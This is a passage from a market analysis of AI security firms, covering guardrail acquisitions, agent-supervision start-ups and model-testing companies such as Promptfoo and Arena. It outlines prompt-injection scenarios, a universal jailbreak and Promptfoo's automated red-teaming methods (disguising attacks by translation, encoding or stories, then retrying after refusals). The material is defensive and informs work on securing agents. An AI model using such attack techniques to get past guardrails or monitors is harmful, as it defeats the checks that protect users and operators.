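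It makes more sense to be strict only where a mistake would be expensive. If 10,000 of the million prompts lead to a refund request, a 1% false-alarm rate on those produces about 100 false alarms a day, which a small team can handle. Questions about opening hours can have a lenient threshold or none.

The 95% in the example also depends on attackers not adapting to the guardrail. Researchers have repeatedly found that determined attackers get past published defences. The bank should still cap the refunds its agent can make, so that a missed attack costs little.

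### Lakera's sale to Check Point

Former Google and Meta employees founded Lakera in 2021. By the time of the sale, it had development centres in Zurich and San Francisco, and 11 of its 70 employees had PhDs, according to Globes' *Check Point buys Swiss AI security co Lakera*.

One of Lakera's advantages was Gandalf, an online game in which players try to trick a chatbot into revealing a password. Before the sale, Lakera told customers that it learned from 100,000 Gandalf attacks a day and updated its threat information daily. Players were giving a small company free examples that competitors would have had to pay people to write. It is less clear how well those examples apply to other uses, since a player seeking a password may write differently from a fraudster who hides payment instructions in a PDF.

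CTech's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security* gave the same price estimate as Globes. The deal closed in the fourth quarter of 2025, and Check Point (2026) reported in its annual results that it had paid about $190 million in net cash. That figure excludes the cash Lakera held and may also exclude stock for employees who stayed, so the $300 million estimate wasn't necessarily wrong. The $190 million was about $2.7 million per Lakera employee and 7% of Check Point's revenue for the year.

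Check Point made Lakera's Zurich office its global research centre for AI security. It also renamed the product Check Point AI Guardrails, although customers still send their text to a web address with Lakera's name in it. The biggest change was probably in distribution. Check Point says it protects more than 100,000 organisations, and its salespeople can now offer them guardrails when discussing other products. Lakera, with 70 people, would have needed many years to reach that many customers on its own.

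### What the buyers paid, and for what

By late 2025, eight security vendors had spent more than $2 billion on guardrail start-ups in 18 months, according to *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* by the research firm Forrester. Forrester lists a price for each deal, but some are estimates. Six of the buyers have published their own figures: Palo Alto Networks (2025) in its annual report, Tenable and CrowdStrike in quarterly reports, SentinelOne in a notice to investors, F5 in its announcement of the deal, and Check Point in its results. The table also includes Acuvity, whose acquisition came after Forrester's list.

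| Start-up | Buyer | Date | Price listed by Forrester | Buyer's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | 2024 | about $500 million | – |
| Apex Security | Tenable | June 2025 | about $105 million | $47.8 million |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | July 2025 | $650 million | $634.5 million |
| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | September 2025 | about $250 million | about $180 million |
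| Pangea | CrowdStrike | September 2025 | $260 million | $222.7 million |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | September 2025 | $180 million | $180 million |
| Aim Security | Cato Networks | 2025 | $300–350 million | – |
| Lakera | Check Point | late 2025 | about $300 million | about $190 million |
| Acuvity | Proofpoint | 2026 | – | – |

Six deals have both a figure from the buyer and an estimate from Forrester. The buyers' figures total $1.46 billion, 17% less than Forrester's $1.75 billion. For Apex, the buyer's figure is less than half the estimate. The prices of Robust Intelligence and Aim Security are available only as estimates, which could be just as far off.

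The companies' own figures aren't quite comparable either. Palo Alto Networks gave Protect AI's employees $106.5 million in stock awards to replace the ones they held, but counted only $27.1 million of this in the price. It will record the other $79.4 million as pay for future work. With that included, Protect AI cost about $714 million, which is more than the estimate. But Protect AI also came with $50.5 million in cash, which Palo Alto Networks did not subtract from the price, as Check Point, Tenable and CrowdStrike did with the cash they acquired.

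When one company buys another, it puts a value on each thing it acquires and records the rest of the price as goodwill. In their filings, the buyers valued Protect AI's technology at $70 million, Pangea's at $13.2 million and Apex's at $6.8 million, which is between 6% and 14% of each price. Nearly all the rest was goodwill, which CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks attribute mainly to the start-ups' employees and the expected gains from combining the businesses. Goodwill is usually most of the price when a large company buys a young one, but technology's share was at the low end for these AI security start-ups. In three earlier purchases of security start-ups, Palo Alto Networks assigned 14% to 29% of the price to technology.

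Low technology values are consistent with a product that a competitor could copy fairly quickly. They are also consistent with Forrester's account that the buyers wanted to hire specialists, save time, and avoid being the only large vendor with nothing to offer in AI security. That last motive comes from competition between sellers, so it can cause a wave of acquisitions even if few customers require the product.

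The start-ups' sales were small compared with those of their buyers. CrowdStrike, Tenable and F5 each told investors that their purchase had no material effect on their results or that they expected none. CrowdStrike had revenue of $1.2 billion in a single quarter, so Pangea, the start-up it bought, might have had a respectable business and still been too small to matter to CrowdStrike's results. But the buyers were mostly paying for demand they expected later.

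The purchases continued in 2026. In August, Fortinet, which sells firewalls, bought Virtue AI (SecurityInfoWatch, *Fortinet Acquires Virtue AI to Expand AI Runtime Security*, 2026), and Anaconda, whose customers are mostly data scientists and developers, bought Enkrypt AI (SecurityInfoWatch, *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform*, 2026). Companies outside the security industry had begun to buy these start-ups too, including OpenAI, which bought the testing company Promptfoo.

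In November, CrowdStrike announced that it would buy Fiddler AI and Dreadnode for a reported $495 million, about four fifths of it for Fiddler. It had bought Pangea 13 months earlier. The company seems to have concluded that its customers need much more than a filter. Fiddler has one, but its software also tests agents before launch and helps developers find the step at which an agent went wrong. Dreadnode attacks agents with more than 100 simulated techniques and ranks the weaknesses it finds. Deutscher reports that CrowdStrike will add Dreadnode's technology to Falcon Guardian, which finds the agents running in a company and checks them against security standards. CrowdStrike is also adding a "kill switch" to Falcon Guardian that lets administrators shut down an agent and cut off its network access.

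### What became of the products

Most buyers have merged the start-ups' products into larger ones. Palo Alto Networks, for example, planned to move Protect AI's technology and staff into Prisma AIRS, a platform that also covers red teaming, model file scanning and agent security, according to RTTNews' *Palo Alto Networks Finalizes Acquisition Of Protect AI* (2025). Forrester told security chiefs that they would soon get prompt filtering in the firewalls and monitoring tools they already had, although integration would take time.

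It also advised them to ask their vendors whether AI security would be included in the package or cost extra. Bundling makes the market harder to measure. Analysts can count a guardrail's sales if it is billed separately, but if it comes with a firewall subscription, nobody can tell how much of the money is for the guardrail, even if the customer pays more for the whole subscription.

SentinelOne's results suggest that a product can keep growing after such a purchase. CTech's *SentinelOne's $24.4 million restructuring charge hits profits as AI security ARR triples*, which covers the quarter that ended in July 2026, reports that the company's annual recurring revenue from AI security tripled and that Prompt Security was one of the fastest-growing parts of that business. SentinelOne's total revenue grew 21%. At least at SentinelOne, then, customers are paying identifiable amounts for AI security.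 However, fast growth is easier from a small base, and SentinelOne decides which products count as AI security.

### Free and bundled guardrails

A company that doesn't want to buy a guardrail from a security vendor has other options. Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer filters as part of their cloud services, and OpenAI offers developers a free classifier for harmful content. Model developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests and ignore planted instructions. Meta and others have released guardrail models with open weights, which anyone can download for free, but a company that uses one still has to pay for computing power and for engineers to tune the thresholds.

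Some sellers include these free models in their own products. The network company Cloudflare, for example, uses Meta's Llama Guard 3 to run the guardrails in its AI gateway, according to its *Usage considerations* (2026). A customer can turn them on without signing a contract with another supplier, but each check counts as usage of Cloudflare's service for running models, so bundled guardrails aren't always free.

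For the bank's agent, a bundled content filter and a prompt injection detector do different jobs, though vendors can call both guardrails. Meta built Llama Guard 3 to recognise harmful content, such as threats or instructions for violence. An order to send a refund to another account contains no such content, so this type of filter could easily let it pass.

Customers can easily switch between guardrail products that do the same job. In LiteLLM's gateway, one setting selects the guardrail, and the options include Lakera and Amazon's Bedrock. A customer with accounts at both can switch by editing a few lines. An independent seller therefore can't easily charge much more than Amazon unless its product is clearly more accurate, which is hard to demonstrate when sellers publish few comparable error rates.

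### Whether separate guardrails will survive

Jonathan Care, an analyst at KuppingerCole, told Zorz in October 2026 that standalone detection of prompt injection was "on borrowed time". He expects larger platforms to absorb it, along with tools that scan model files or list the components of an AI system.

Care draws on the history of fraud detection, a market he helped define as an analyst at Gartner. Early sellers each offered one piece, such as a way to recognise a customer's device or a set of rules for suspicious payments. Fraud detection became a real market once buyers wanted to combine these signals and decide on each transaction as it happened. He thinks the AI security products that last will likewise decide what an agent may do, and on whose behalf, as it acts.

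The bank's agent shows why that might be worth more than a filter. Suppose a customer politely asks for a $20 refund. A classifier that reads only the text finds nothing wrong. A system with access to the bank's records might detect that the request comes from one customer's session while the refund would go to another customer's account, and it could stop the payment without having to recognise an attack in the wording. This also reduces the problem of rare events, because a mismatch between accounts is a much more specific warning sign than an odd sentence.

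Investors are still funding independent companies. On 3 September 2026, HiddenLayer announced a $100 million round for protecting running AI systems, particularly coding agents (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*). On the same day, AIR Security launched publicly with $50 million and a firewall for agents (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*). Its product checks the plug-ins and tools an agent uses for malicious instructions and excessive permissions. Both companies sell more than a prompt filter, so their success wouldn't contradict Care.

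The best argument for an independent guardrail is neutrality. A bank that uses models from three developers will want one set of rules for all of them, and it may not want a developer to be the only judge of whether its own model behaved well. A developer's filter also covers only that developer's models, so the bank would have to start again if it switched developers. But neutrality does little to protect start-ups from security companies, because Check Point's guardrail is also independent of the model developers. Resellers are sceptical of narrow products too. According to Alspach, the reseller Presidio increasingly prioritises separating start-ups with lasting uses from those that offer a single feature.

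Care is probably right about filters that only look for prompt injection in text. They are easy to replace, and the companies that already handle the traffic can add them cheaply. Controls on what agents may do have better prospects as separate products because they have to fit each customer's systems and permissions.

A protection can thus become universal while the separate market for it shrinks. This partly happened with antivirus software. Microsoft built a free version into Windows, so nearly every new Windows computer has one, and many households stopped paying for another. Companies still buy stronger products, including CrowdStrike's. If guardrails follow the same path, falling sales at specialist companies would not mean that fewer applications are protected. Many buyers would also receive guardrails by default, so universal use would not show that buyers had demanded them.

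This makes the wording of a contract more important. If the bank only asks whether its vendor uses guardrails, almost every vendor will soon be able to say yes, and no one will lose a sale over the answer. The bank would learn more by asking which attacks the guardrail looks for, which texts and tool calls it checks, at what threshold, and whether it blocks what it finds. A vendor with a content filter in detect mode could truthfully say it has a guardrail, even though the instruction in the fraudster's PDF would still reach the model.

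## White Circle, Noma and software that supervises AI agents

A chatbot's mistakes are mostly in what it writes, so a filter that reads text can catch many of them. An agent holds credentials, calls tools and acts for somebody, so it can do damage without writing anything suspicious. *Four Governance Questions to Ask Before an AI Agent Goes Live*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, warns that an agent with a valid login can still act against the purpose it was given access for. According to Docker, which makes tools that developers use to run applications, agents usually sign in as an employee instead of using their own login. They can then read, change or delete anything the employee can, and every system records their actions as the employee's.

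Software for supervising agents finds the agents in use, gives each an identity and a human owner, limits its permissions to its task, allows or blocks each action, and keeps a log.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a customer of the bank tells its customer-service agent that a hotel charged her card twice, and asks it to get the money back. The agent has to find the two payments, open a dispute and write to the hotel. It passes the letter to a second agent, which someone on the disputes team built in an afternoon.

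The bank knows about the first agent because it bought it, but it may not know about the second. Speakeasy, a software company that sells controls for agents, says almost none of the agents employees set up went through procurement or were listed in their company's asset register. Discovery software searches a company's systems for these agents and lists what each can access. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, ranks companies on five stages of maturity. At the lowest stage, a company has no inventory and can't say during an incident what its agents did. At the next stage, it knows which credentials exist but not what they give access to or who owns them.

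Okta's *Governing agentic execution* cites a Gartner prediction that the average global Fortune 500 company will have more than 150,000 agents in 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. Okta sells identity software, and a ten-thousandfold rise in three years is hard to believe. Even if the forecast is a hundred times too high, the company would have 1,500 agents, too many to track in a spreadsheet.

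Each agent also needs its own identity. Trent (2026), in *Practical Zero-Trust Controls for Production AI Agents*, advises companies never to let an agent use a person's account or one that other systems share. Each agent should also have a named owner, here perhaps the head of disputes, who is responsible for what it does. Handovers between agents make this harder, because the record for the letter has to show the customer, the first agent and the second. Okta's *Securing the agentic enterprise* describes a system Uber built for this, in which agents have cryptographic identities and exchange a token at every step, so that each use of a tool can be traced back to a person. Okta adds that most companies will never have the engineers to build such a system. This is probably true, but Okta also has an interest in saying so because it sells one.

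The permissions should then be as narrow as the task. Here the agents need to read card payments on one account, open one dispute and send one message. Trent recommends making "read mail" and "send mail" separate permissions and separate tools. C1's *Four Things Your Identity Stack Needs Before Agents Hit Production*, also from a seller, suggests credentials that expire in under sixty seconds, so that a stolen one is soon useless. OpenAI's paper on agent security gives companies similar advice and recommends stronger controls as the possible damage grows.

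Narrow permissions can still be risky in combination, because an agent that may both read statements and send messages can send statements to outsiders. The second agent might attach a year of the customer's statements to its letter when the hotel needs to see only two payments. The customer is real, the credentials are valid and the hotel is the right recipient. A prompt injection filter would find nothing, because nobody has attacked the agent. Cyera's *Building the Control Plane to Secure Agentic Endpoints* gives a similar hypothetical, in which a coding agent puts customers' records into a support ticket.

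Catching this mistake requires software that knows the task and makes a decision when the agent acts. The article *What CISOs Should Avoid Now* describes how a product from the identity company Saviynt does this. The software checks whether the action fits the agent's purpose and whether the agent is acting alone, for a person or for another agent. If the action falls outside the limits, the software blocks it or sends it to a person for approval. In the example, it holds the letter, and an employee removes the extra pages.

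Trent would go further and have a person approve every action that changes something outside the agent's own workspace, or at least get a prominent notice of it. This is safer but expensive. If the bank handles 5,000 disputes a day and each approval takes a minute, it needs about ten people approving full-time. If the software holds only the most unusual 2%, one person can approve them in less than two hours. The value of such a product therefore depends mostly on how well it picks the 2%, and sellers publish little about that.

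The log of the whole request might look like this:

| Who | Action | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-service agent, for the customer | Reads March card payments | Allowed |
| Customer-service agent, for the customer | Opens a dispute over the second payment | Allowed |
| Customer-service agent, for the customer | Asks the letter-writing agent for a letter | Allowed |
| Letter-writing agent, for the customer-service agent and the customer | Tries to send the hotel a year of statements | Held for approval |
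| Employee in the disputes team | Removes the extra pages and approves | Sent |

Trent also wants the log to include the agent's plan, the details of each tool call and the result, so that staff can find out in under two minutes why an agent did something. A plan isn't always an accurate account of why the agent acted, so the record of actions is better evidence. JPMorganChase's *Securing Agentic AI* calls for complete records that reveal any tampering, for use in audits and investigations.

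If the bank's agent runs on the vendor's computers, the log is stored there too. The bank's supervision software may record only the requests that reach the bank's systems. To reconstruct the rest, the bank needs a contract that gives it access to the vendor's log.

### White Circle

White Circle, a Paris start-up, focuses on deciding whether to allow what a model or agent is about to do. Its chief executive, Denis Shilov, became known in late 2024 for a universal jailbreak, a reusable prompt that made every leading model answer questions it should have refused. According to *White Circle raises $11 million to stop AI models from going rogue* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic then invited him to test its models privately. He came to think that jailbreaks were only part of the problem, because companies had few ways to control models already in use.

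White Circle announced its $11 million seed round in May 2026, when it had 20 employees. Customers write their own rules, and its models apply them to the inputs and outputs of the customers' AI. For example, the models might stop a customer-service bot from promising a refund it can't give, or a coding agent from deleting files.

In December, less than seven months later, White Circle raised another $60 million at a headline valuation of $500 million. DST Global Partners led the round (Dina, 2026, *White Circle raises $60M to supervise AI agents in real time*). By then, White Circle's product also judged the whole sequence of steps in an agent's run. The company says this takes 100 to 400 times as many API calls (requests from one program to another) per interaction as a chatbot needed in 2023.

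That multiple would make supervision much more expensive. At the earlier hypothetical price of $0.20 per thousand checks, a million agent interactions with 100 to 400 checks each would cost $20,000 to $80,000, compared with $200 for a million prompts checked once. Delays could also add up. White Circle says its models must decide in under 100 milliseconds, but 200 consecutive checks of that length would take 20 seconds. The seller also has to pay for the computing, and White Circle will spend part of the new money on its own clusters of AI chips.

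Lovable, whose software builds applications from plain-language descriptions, is the only customer that either article names. The others are companies in fintech, law, education and software. Neither article gives White Circle's revenue. Nolan reports that the platform had processed more than a billion API requests by May. At $0.20 per thousand, a billion requests would have brought in only about $200,000. If White Circle had the $3 million in annual recurring revenue that DataTribe now associates with a strong Series A, the valuation would be about 167 times revenue, and investors would be paying almost entirely for future growth.

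Shilov makes the same neutrality argument that favours independent guardrails, and adds that developers charge for input and output text even when a model refuses a request, which weakens their incentive to block abuse earlier. But a developer whose agent empties a customer's account would lose far more than it earns from a few refused requests. The seed investors included people who work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, so at least some insiders seem to expect demand for outside supervision.

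White Circle also does research, which helps it present itself as an outside check on the developers. Its KillBench study ran more than a million experiments on 15 models, making them choose which of two fictional people would die. The choices changed with details such as nationality or phone brand, and the effect grew when the models had to answer in a fixed format. This is good evidence that models can have hidden biases, but it doesn't measure how often White Circle's product stops a bad action, which a bank would want to know.

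### Noma and a crowded field

Noma Security, founded in 2023, raised $100 million in 2025, well before White Circle's first round. Its product automatically finds where a company is building AI applications and agents, and works out which data and systems they can reach. It then ranks the risks and protects the agents while they run. In February 2026 Noma hired an experienced sales executive, Ted Plumis, to work with resellers and service providers. Alspach reports the hire in a profile that doesn't include customer names or revenue. The hire makes sense because Noma competes with security vendors whose salespeople already visit most large firms.

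Several competitors have since raised as much or more, with pitches that are hard to tell apart. SiliconANGLE reported Neo Security's round in *Neo Security bags $100M to build the secure control layer* (2026) and Zenity's two weeks later in *Israeli startup Zenity bags $125M in funding to build the security layer* (2026). Between the two, Globes published *Israeli AI security co Onyx Security raises $113m* (2026), about a platform for discovering, managing and governing agents. Smaller rounds followed in the autumn, including Rein Security's, covered in Wheatley's *Rein Security raises $25M to rein in insecure AI agents* (2026), and several in Stanciuc's *Vero Security raises $11M seed to police AI agents at work* (2026).

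| Company | Announced in 2026 | Round |
|---|---|---|
| Neo Security | July | $100 million |
| Onyx Security | July | $113 million |
| Zenity | August | $125 million |
| Rein Security | October | $25 million |
| Pluto Security | October | $42 million |
| Bay | November | $50 million |
| Vero Security | November | $11 million |
| Dante Security | November | $10 million |
| White Circle | December | $60 million |

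These nine rounds total $536 million in less than five months. The rounds that HiddenLayer and AIR Security announced in September bring the total to $686 million, more than the $626 million that New Market Pitch counted for all AI safety companies in 2025. New Market Pitch might not count every company on this list, but the comparison shows how quickly money has moved into supervising agents. Agent supervision also dominates recent seed deals in AI security.

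The youngest companies have each started with a different part of supervising agents. Vero checks the prompts and actions of the AI tools that employees use, and can stop a coding agent from reading keys it doesn't need. It says several Fortune 500 companies already use its software. Dante finds agents, traces what they did and assigns each one a human owner. It is less than a year old and is only now getting its first paying customers, according to *Dante Security exits stealth with $10M to make AI agents accountable* (Dina, 2026). Runlayer focuses on the connections between agents and their tools. All of these products could easily add features the others already have.

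Buyers will have trouble comparing these products. In *A Field Guide to the AI Security Market*, Zeltser (2026) complains that vendors name products after ambitions rather than capabilities, and that one demonstration can support several pitches. Zeltser and a colleague have sorted the products into a grid of eight kinds of AI asset and six security functions. Some cells contain many products and others few, so a company could buy several and still have to assign staff to cover the gaps.

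Gartner expects the market for securing AI to grow from $2.8 billion in 2026 to almost $7.7 billion in 2028, according to *管住AI，成了一门新生意* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Even a market of that size may not support this many similar companies, particularly if larger vendors add the same functions to products they already sell.

### Larger companies buy the identity specialists

Those vendors have already started acquiring other companies. Cyera completed its $1 billion purchase of Oasis Security in September 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Cyera raises $400M more amid AI agent security push*). Oasis maps the accounts that agents use to log in, identifies which agent uses each one, and flags permissions that are too broad. Cyera's Agent Guardian inventories the agents that touch a company's data and can block an action or quarantine an agent. Together, the products cover most of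 the five jobs. They should also help with the year of hotel statements, because Oasis's software can identify the agent and Cyera's can determine how sensitive the data is.

Cisco's purchase of Astrix and 1Password's purchase of Apono were similar, and Zorz also lists Check Point's purchase of Cyata. Check Point had bought Lakera only in late 2025, and it evidently decided that a company selling guardrails also needs to know which agents its customers have and what those agents are allowed to do.

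The buyers come from different parts of the industry. Cyera protects data, Cisco and Check Point protect networks, and 1Password manages passwords. Each can argue that supervising agents is a natural extension of its business. *AI agent identity security demands layered defenses, Omdia says* (Faye, 2026) reports that customers are weighing data platforms against identity tools, and that the research firm Omdia thinks they need several layers of defense.

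Identity companies are best placed to register agents and issue their credentials, since they already do this for employees. They are less suited to deciding on individual actions, because checking a login does little to establish whether a letter should include a year of statements. That decision requires knowledge of the data and the task, so Cyera or an independent company such as White Circle has a better chance in that part of the market. The inventory and the log will probably become standard parts of larger platforms.

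The purchases also create new competitors. Vero's chief executive, Elad Tessler, used to lead product development at Astrix.

### Lists of controls and conditions of purchase

If supervision were a standard requirement, buyers would have a list of controls and refuse agents that lacked them. One of many such lists is the analyst firm KuppingerCole's blueprint for controlling agents, which has four elements: identity, authorisation based on written policies, governance and oversight, and accountability. The firm also argues that the policies should take account of what an agent is trying to do, and that companies should enforce them throughout the agent's work.

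The blueprint comes from a report that Ping Identity (2026), which sells identity software, commissioned and then described as a good match for its own products. In its announcement, the company also exaggerates the problem by citing an IBM report for the claim that 97% of organisations lack adequate access controls for AI. IBM found that rate only among the 13% of organisations in its study that had suffered an AI-related breach.

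Other lists overlap heavily with this one. *Chatbot-only governance is over*, Holt's piece for the British computing society BCS, recommends stronger identity controls, human approval, monitoring and a rapid way to shut agents down. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, the Center for Internet Security, whose security checklists many companies use, has published three guides that extend its controls to agents and their tools. This agreement would make it fairly easy for buyers to adopt a common list.

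There seems to be no public case yet of a buyer making one of these lists a condition of purchase. JPMorganChase comes closest among the large companies, since it buys a great deal of software and has published what it thinks agents need. But in its paper it takes a position on security and doesn't tell suppliers that they will lose the sale without tamper-evident records. Most of the five questions that Okta attributes to oversight committees are about a company's own agents, such as who owns each one and whether there is a tested kill switch. A company can buy supervision software to help answer those without asking its suppliers anything. One question covers third-party risk in the agent supply chain, but a company could ask suppliers about that risk without rejecting any of them over the answer.

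Even companies that see the need for these products may not fund them. "The security blueprint exists. The budget doesn't," writes Okta, which would gain from saying the opposite. The gap is wider in China, where 虎嗅网 reports that most companies have yet to put AI into their actual business and so have no budget for securing it. People in the industry expect such products to become mandatory only after companies suffer losses, or after regulators introduce a compulsory standard like China's 3C product certification.

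Existing certificates could make supervision a condition of sale sooner. ISO 27001 is an international standard for information security, and many buyers already ask suppliers for a certificate. Speakeasy argues that fourteen of its controls already apply to agents, including those on listing assets, managing identities and monitoring applications, and that companies need no new framework or second audit. If auditors agree, a software company that doesn't know which agents it runs could lose its certificate, and then lose sales to buyers who require one. Buyers would then in effect require supervision, even if their contracts never mentioned agents. However, an auditor could check the list of agents and their identities without testing whether the software stops a bad letter.

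The Cloud Security Alliance lists six conditions that a company should meet before it deploys agents. One of them, a tested way to revoke an agent's access within seconds, would be easy to put in a contract. Before signing, the bank could ask the vendor to cut off the agent in the middle of a dispute, and time how long it takes.

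## Promptfoo, LMArena and Goodfire, which test and inspect models

A software vendor needs to know how an agent tends to fail before it can set a guardrail's threshold or decide what the agent may do. Three companies sell this knowledge in different forms. Promptfoo, which OpenAI now owns, makes software that tests applications built on models. LMArena, which renamed itself Arena in January 2026, ranks models by people's votes. Goodfire examines the computations inside models.

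### How a Promptfoo test suite works

Many developers used to test a prompt by trying a few examples and reading the answers. Promptfoo began in 2024 as a free tool to replace this habit. Repo Explainer's *Promptfoo* describes the basic design: one text file configures the tests, one command runs them on many models, and more than 50 types of check decide whether an answer passes. The vendor of the bank's customer-service agent might start with tests like these:

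| Customer's message | Check |
|---|---|
| "What does an unarranged overdraft cost?" | The answer contains the figure from the fee schedule |
| "Please refund my $20 card fee" | The agent calls the refund tool once, for this customer's account and no more than $20 |
| "What's my sister's balance?" | The answer contains no balance |
| "I can't pay my card bill this month" | The answer offers help and promises nothing the bank doesn't offer |

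Ordinary code can run the first three checks. The last needs judgement, so Promptfoo can have a second model grade the answer against a written rule. That requires an extra model call for each answer, and the grader can be wrong.

The vendor can have its build system run the whole test suite whenever a programmer changes the agent, and stop the release if too many tests fail. The vendor should also run the suite on a schedule, because the model developer may update the model even when the vendor's code hasn't changed.

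One clean run is limited evidence because models can answer the same question differently each time. A test that fails 2% of the time has only a 64% chance of failing at least once in 50 runs. If the agent answers 500 varied fee questions without a mistake, the vendor can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 0.6% (3 / 500). That still allows up to 30 wrong answers a day if customers ask 5,000 such questions, and the estimate holds only if their questions are similar to the ones tested.

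For red teaming, the vendor describes what the agent is for and chooses the risks to test, and the software writes the attacks. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026) lists prompt injection, data leakage, jailbreaks and unsafe use of tools among the risks the software covers. A model first writes plain attacks, such as a request for another customer's address. The software then disguises them, for instance by translating or encoding them or putting them in a story. In longer attacks, the attacking model reads each refusal and tries again. A grader decides which attacks succeeded, and the vendor can add those to its regular test suite to check that later changes don't reintroduce the vulnerability.

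The open-source version includes the tests and the red teaming. Large companies pay mostly for tools to manage the results. According to the market-research firm Sacra, paying customers get a shared dashboard where security and compliance staff can sort findings by severity and track many applications at once. They can also turn a successful attack into a rule that blocks similar ones in live use. This division is sensible because engineers can adopt the tool without requesting funds, and the compliance department, which has a budget, later wants the records.

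Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, write in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the tool has more than 350,000 developer users, with 130,000 active each month, and that teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 rely on it. They reached this scale with 23 people. Futurum Group's *OpenAI Acquires Promptfoo, Gaining 25% Foothold in Fortune 500 Enterprises* treats the Fortune 500 figure as a commercial foothold. That may be too generous, because a company could be counted if one engineer uses the free version, and neither the founders nor OpenAI said how many of these companies pay.

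### Can OpenAI's tool judge OpenAI's rivals?

OpenAI (2026) announced the purchase on 9 March and said it would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for running companies' AI agents. Frontier would test agents automatically and produce reports for customers that must document their testing. Neither side disclosed the price, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026). Promptfoo joined OpenAI within a week. It kept its open-source licence, and its founders promised to continue supporting other developers' models.

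The promise matters because many customers use Promptfoo to choose between models. TinyFish, which sells AI web agents, argued in its newsletter that developers had trusted the tool because no model developer owned it. It also pointed out that OpenAI had announced no separation between the open-source project and OpenAI's own product.

The ownership matters more when a model grades the answers than when code does. Anyone can read the code that checks whether an answer contains the right overdraft fee, but a grader model leaves more room for bias. Arena found in September 2026 that language models acting as judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do, and according to TinyFish, Promptfoo's default red-team grader already ran on OpenAI's GPT-5. This doesn't prove that the grader favours OpenAI, because a red-team grader applies a rule to one answer rather than choosing between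 two. Still, a company comparing several developers' models should use a grader from a developer outside the comparison and have people check a sample of its grades.

OpenAI could also bias the tool in its own favor less visibly, by choosing which attacks to add first or how quickly to support a rival's new model. Users could then copy the code and continue without OpenAI, but they would have a harder time replacing the 248 contributors TinyFish counted.

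Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* predicts that the acquisition will cause trouble for Promptfoo in procurement, because buyers who use several developers' models now have a reason to prefer another supplier. One alternative it names is Protect AI, whose owner, Palo Alto Networks, has no frontier model of its own to favour.

The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invested in both Promptfoo and Arena, had made the case against such a sale. Midha (2025) explained in *Investing in LMArena* that the firm was backing Arena because "no enterprise will bet their business on systems evaluated by their own creators". Less than ten months later, Promptfoo agreed to join a company that creates AI systems.

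On Frontier, a customer could get the model, the platform and the tests from OpenAI. This arrangement is fine for finding faults, which every developer should do, but it gives the customer weak assurance that the product is safe. The assurance is weaker still for agents built on competitors' models. TinyFish reports that OpenAI had published no technical documentation on how the tests would apply to those agents.

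A more basic problem for the bank in the example is that its vendor chooses the questions. A vendor can pass an easy test suite with any tool, whoever owns the tool. The bank would learn more by supplying some of the questions and keeping them secret until the test.

### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

Arena started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer before learning the models' names. Arena says visitors had cast more than 82 million votes by June 2026.

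A simple count of wins would flatter a model that had mostly met weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each model *i* a strength β*ᵢ* and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β*ᵢ* − β*ⱼ*))

A model's chance of beating another depends only on the difference in their strengths, so two equally strong models each win half the time. The leaderboard converts strengths to the points scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, by multiplying them by 400 / ln 10, or about 174.

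Suppose three models, A, B and C, meet in pairs, with 1,000 votes for each pair:

| Pair | Votes won by the first model | Share predicted after fitting |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 600 (60%) | 55% |
| B against C | 700 (70%) | 65% |
| A against C | 650 (65%) | 70% |

A won 1,250 of its 2,000 contests, B won 1,100 and C won 650. The software finds the strengths at which each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, which puts A 36 points above B and B 109 points above C. The predictions miss every pair's result by about 5 percentage points, because one number per model can't represent the fact that A beat B but B did better against C than A did. Real models differ in this way when, say, one is better at code and another at letters.

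The gaps between leading models are often small compared with the uncertainty in their scores. A thousand votes between two evenly matched models give the gap to within about 22 points either way, and narrowing that to 2 points takes roughly 116,000 votes. Arena therefore publishes a "rank spread" next to each rank, which gives the best and worst positions consistent with the votes. A model in third place with a spread of 1 to 6 may not be better than the one in fifth. Ties made up more than a third of the votes in data from the early years, and the basic formula doesn't account for them. The usual fix is to count a tie as half a win for each side.

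### The companies in the ranking pay for it

Arena's public site is free. Its revenue comes from AI Evaluations, a service introduced in September 2025. Model developers and other companies pay for a detailed analysis of how their models perform with Arena's users, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that they also receive samples of the feedback data. Annualised revenue reached $30 million in December 2025 and $100 million by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

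Arena calculated the annualised figure of $100 million by scaling up a recent period to a full year, so it corresponds to a little over $8 million a month. Customers pay for what they use, and the chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, acknowledged that this isn't recurring revenue in the usual sense. He also said that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which supply developers with human feedback for training. So much of the money appears to come from budgets for improving models.

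Bort (2026) reported in *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product* that a $150 million round in January valued the company at $1.7 billion, nearly triple its $600 million valuation the previous May. In October, the company, Arena, raised another $200 million at $3.1 billion, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The January valuation was about 57 times annualised revenue, and the October valuation was about 31 times June's annualised revenue, so revenue has grown faster than the valuation. The business also isn't easy to copy. Yupp, the only other start-up with a crowdsourced ranking, shut down in March after raising $33 million.

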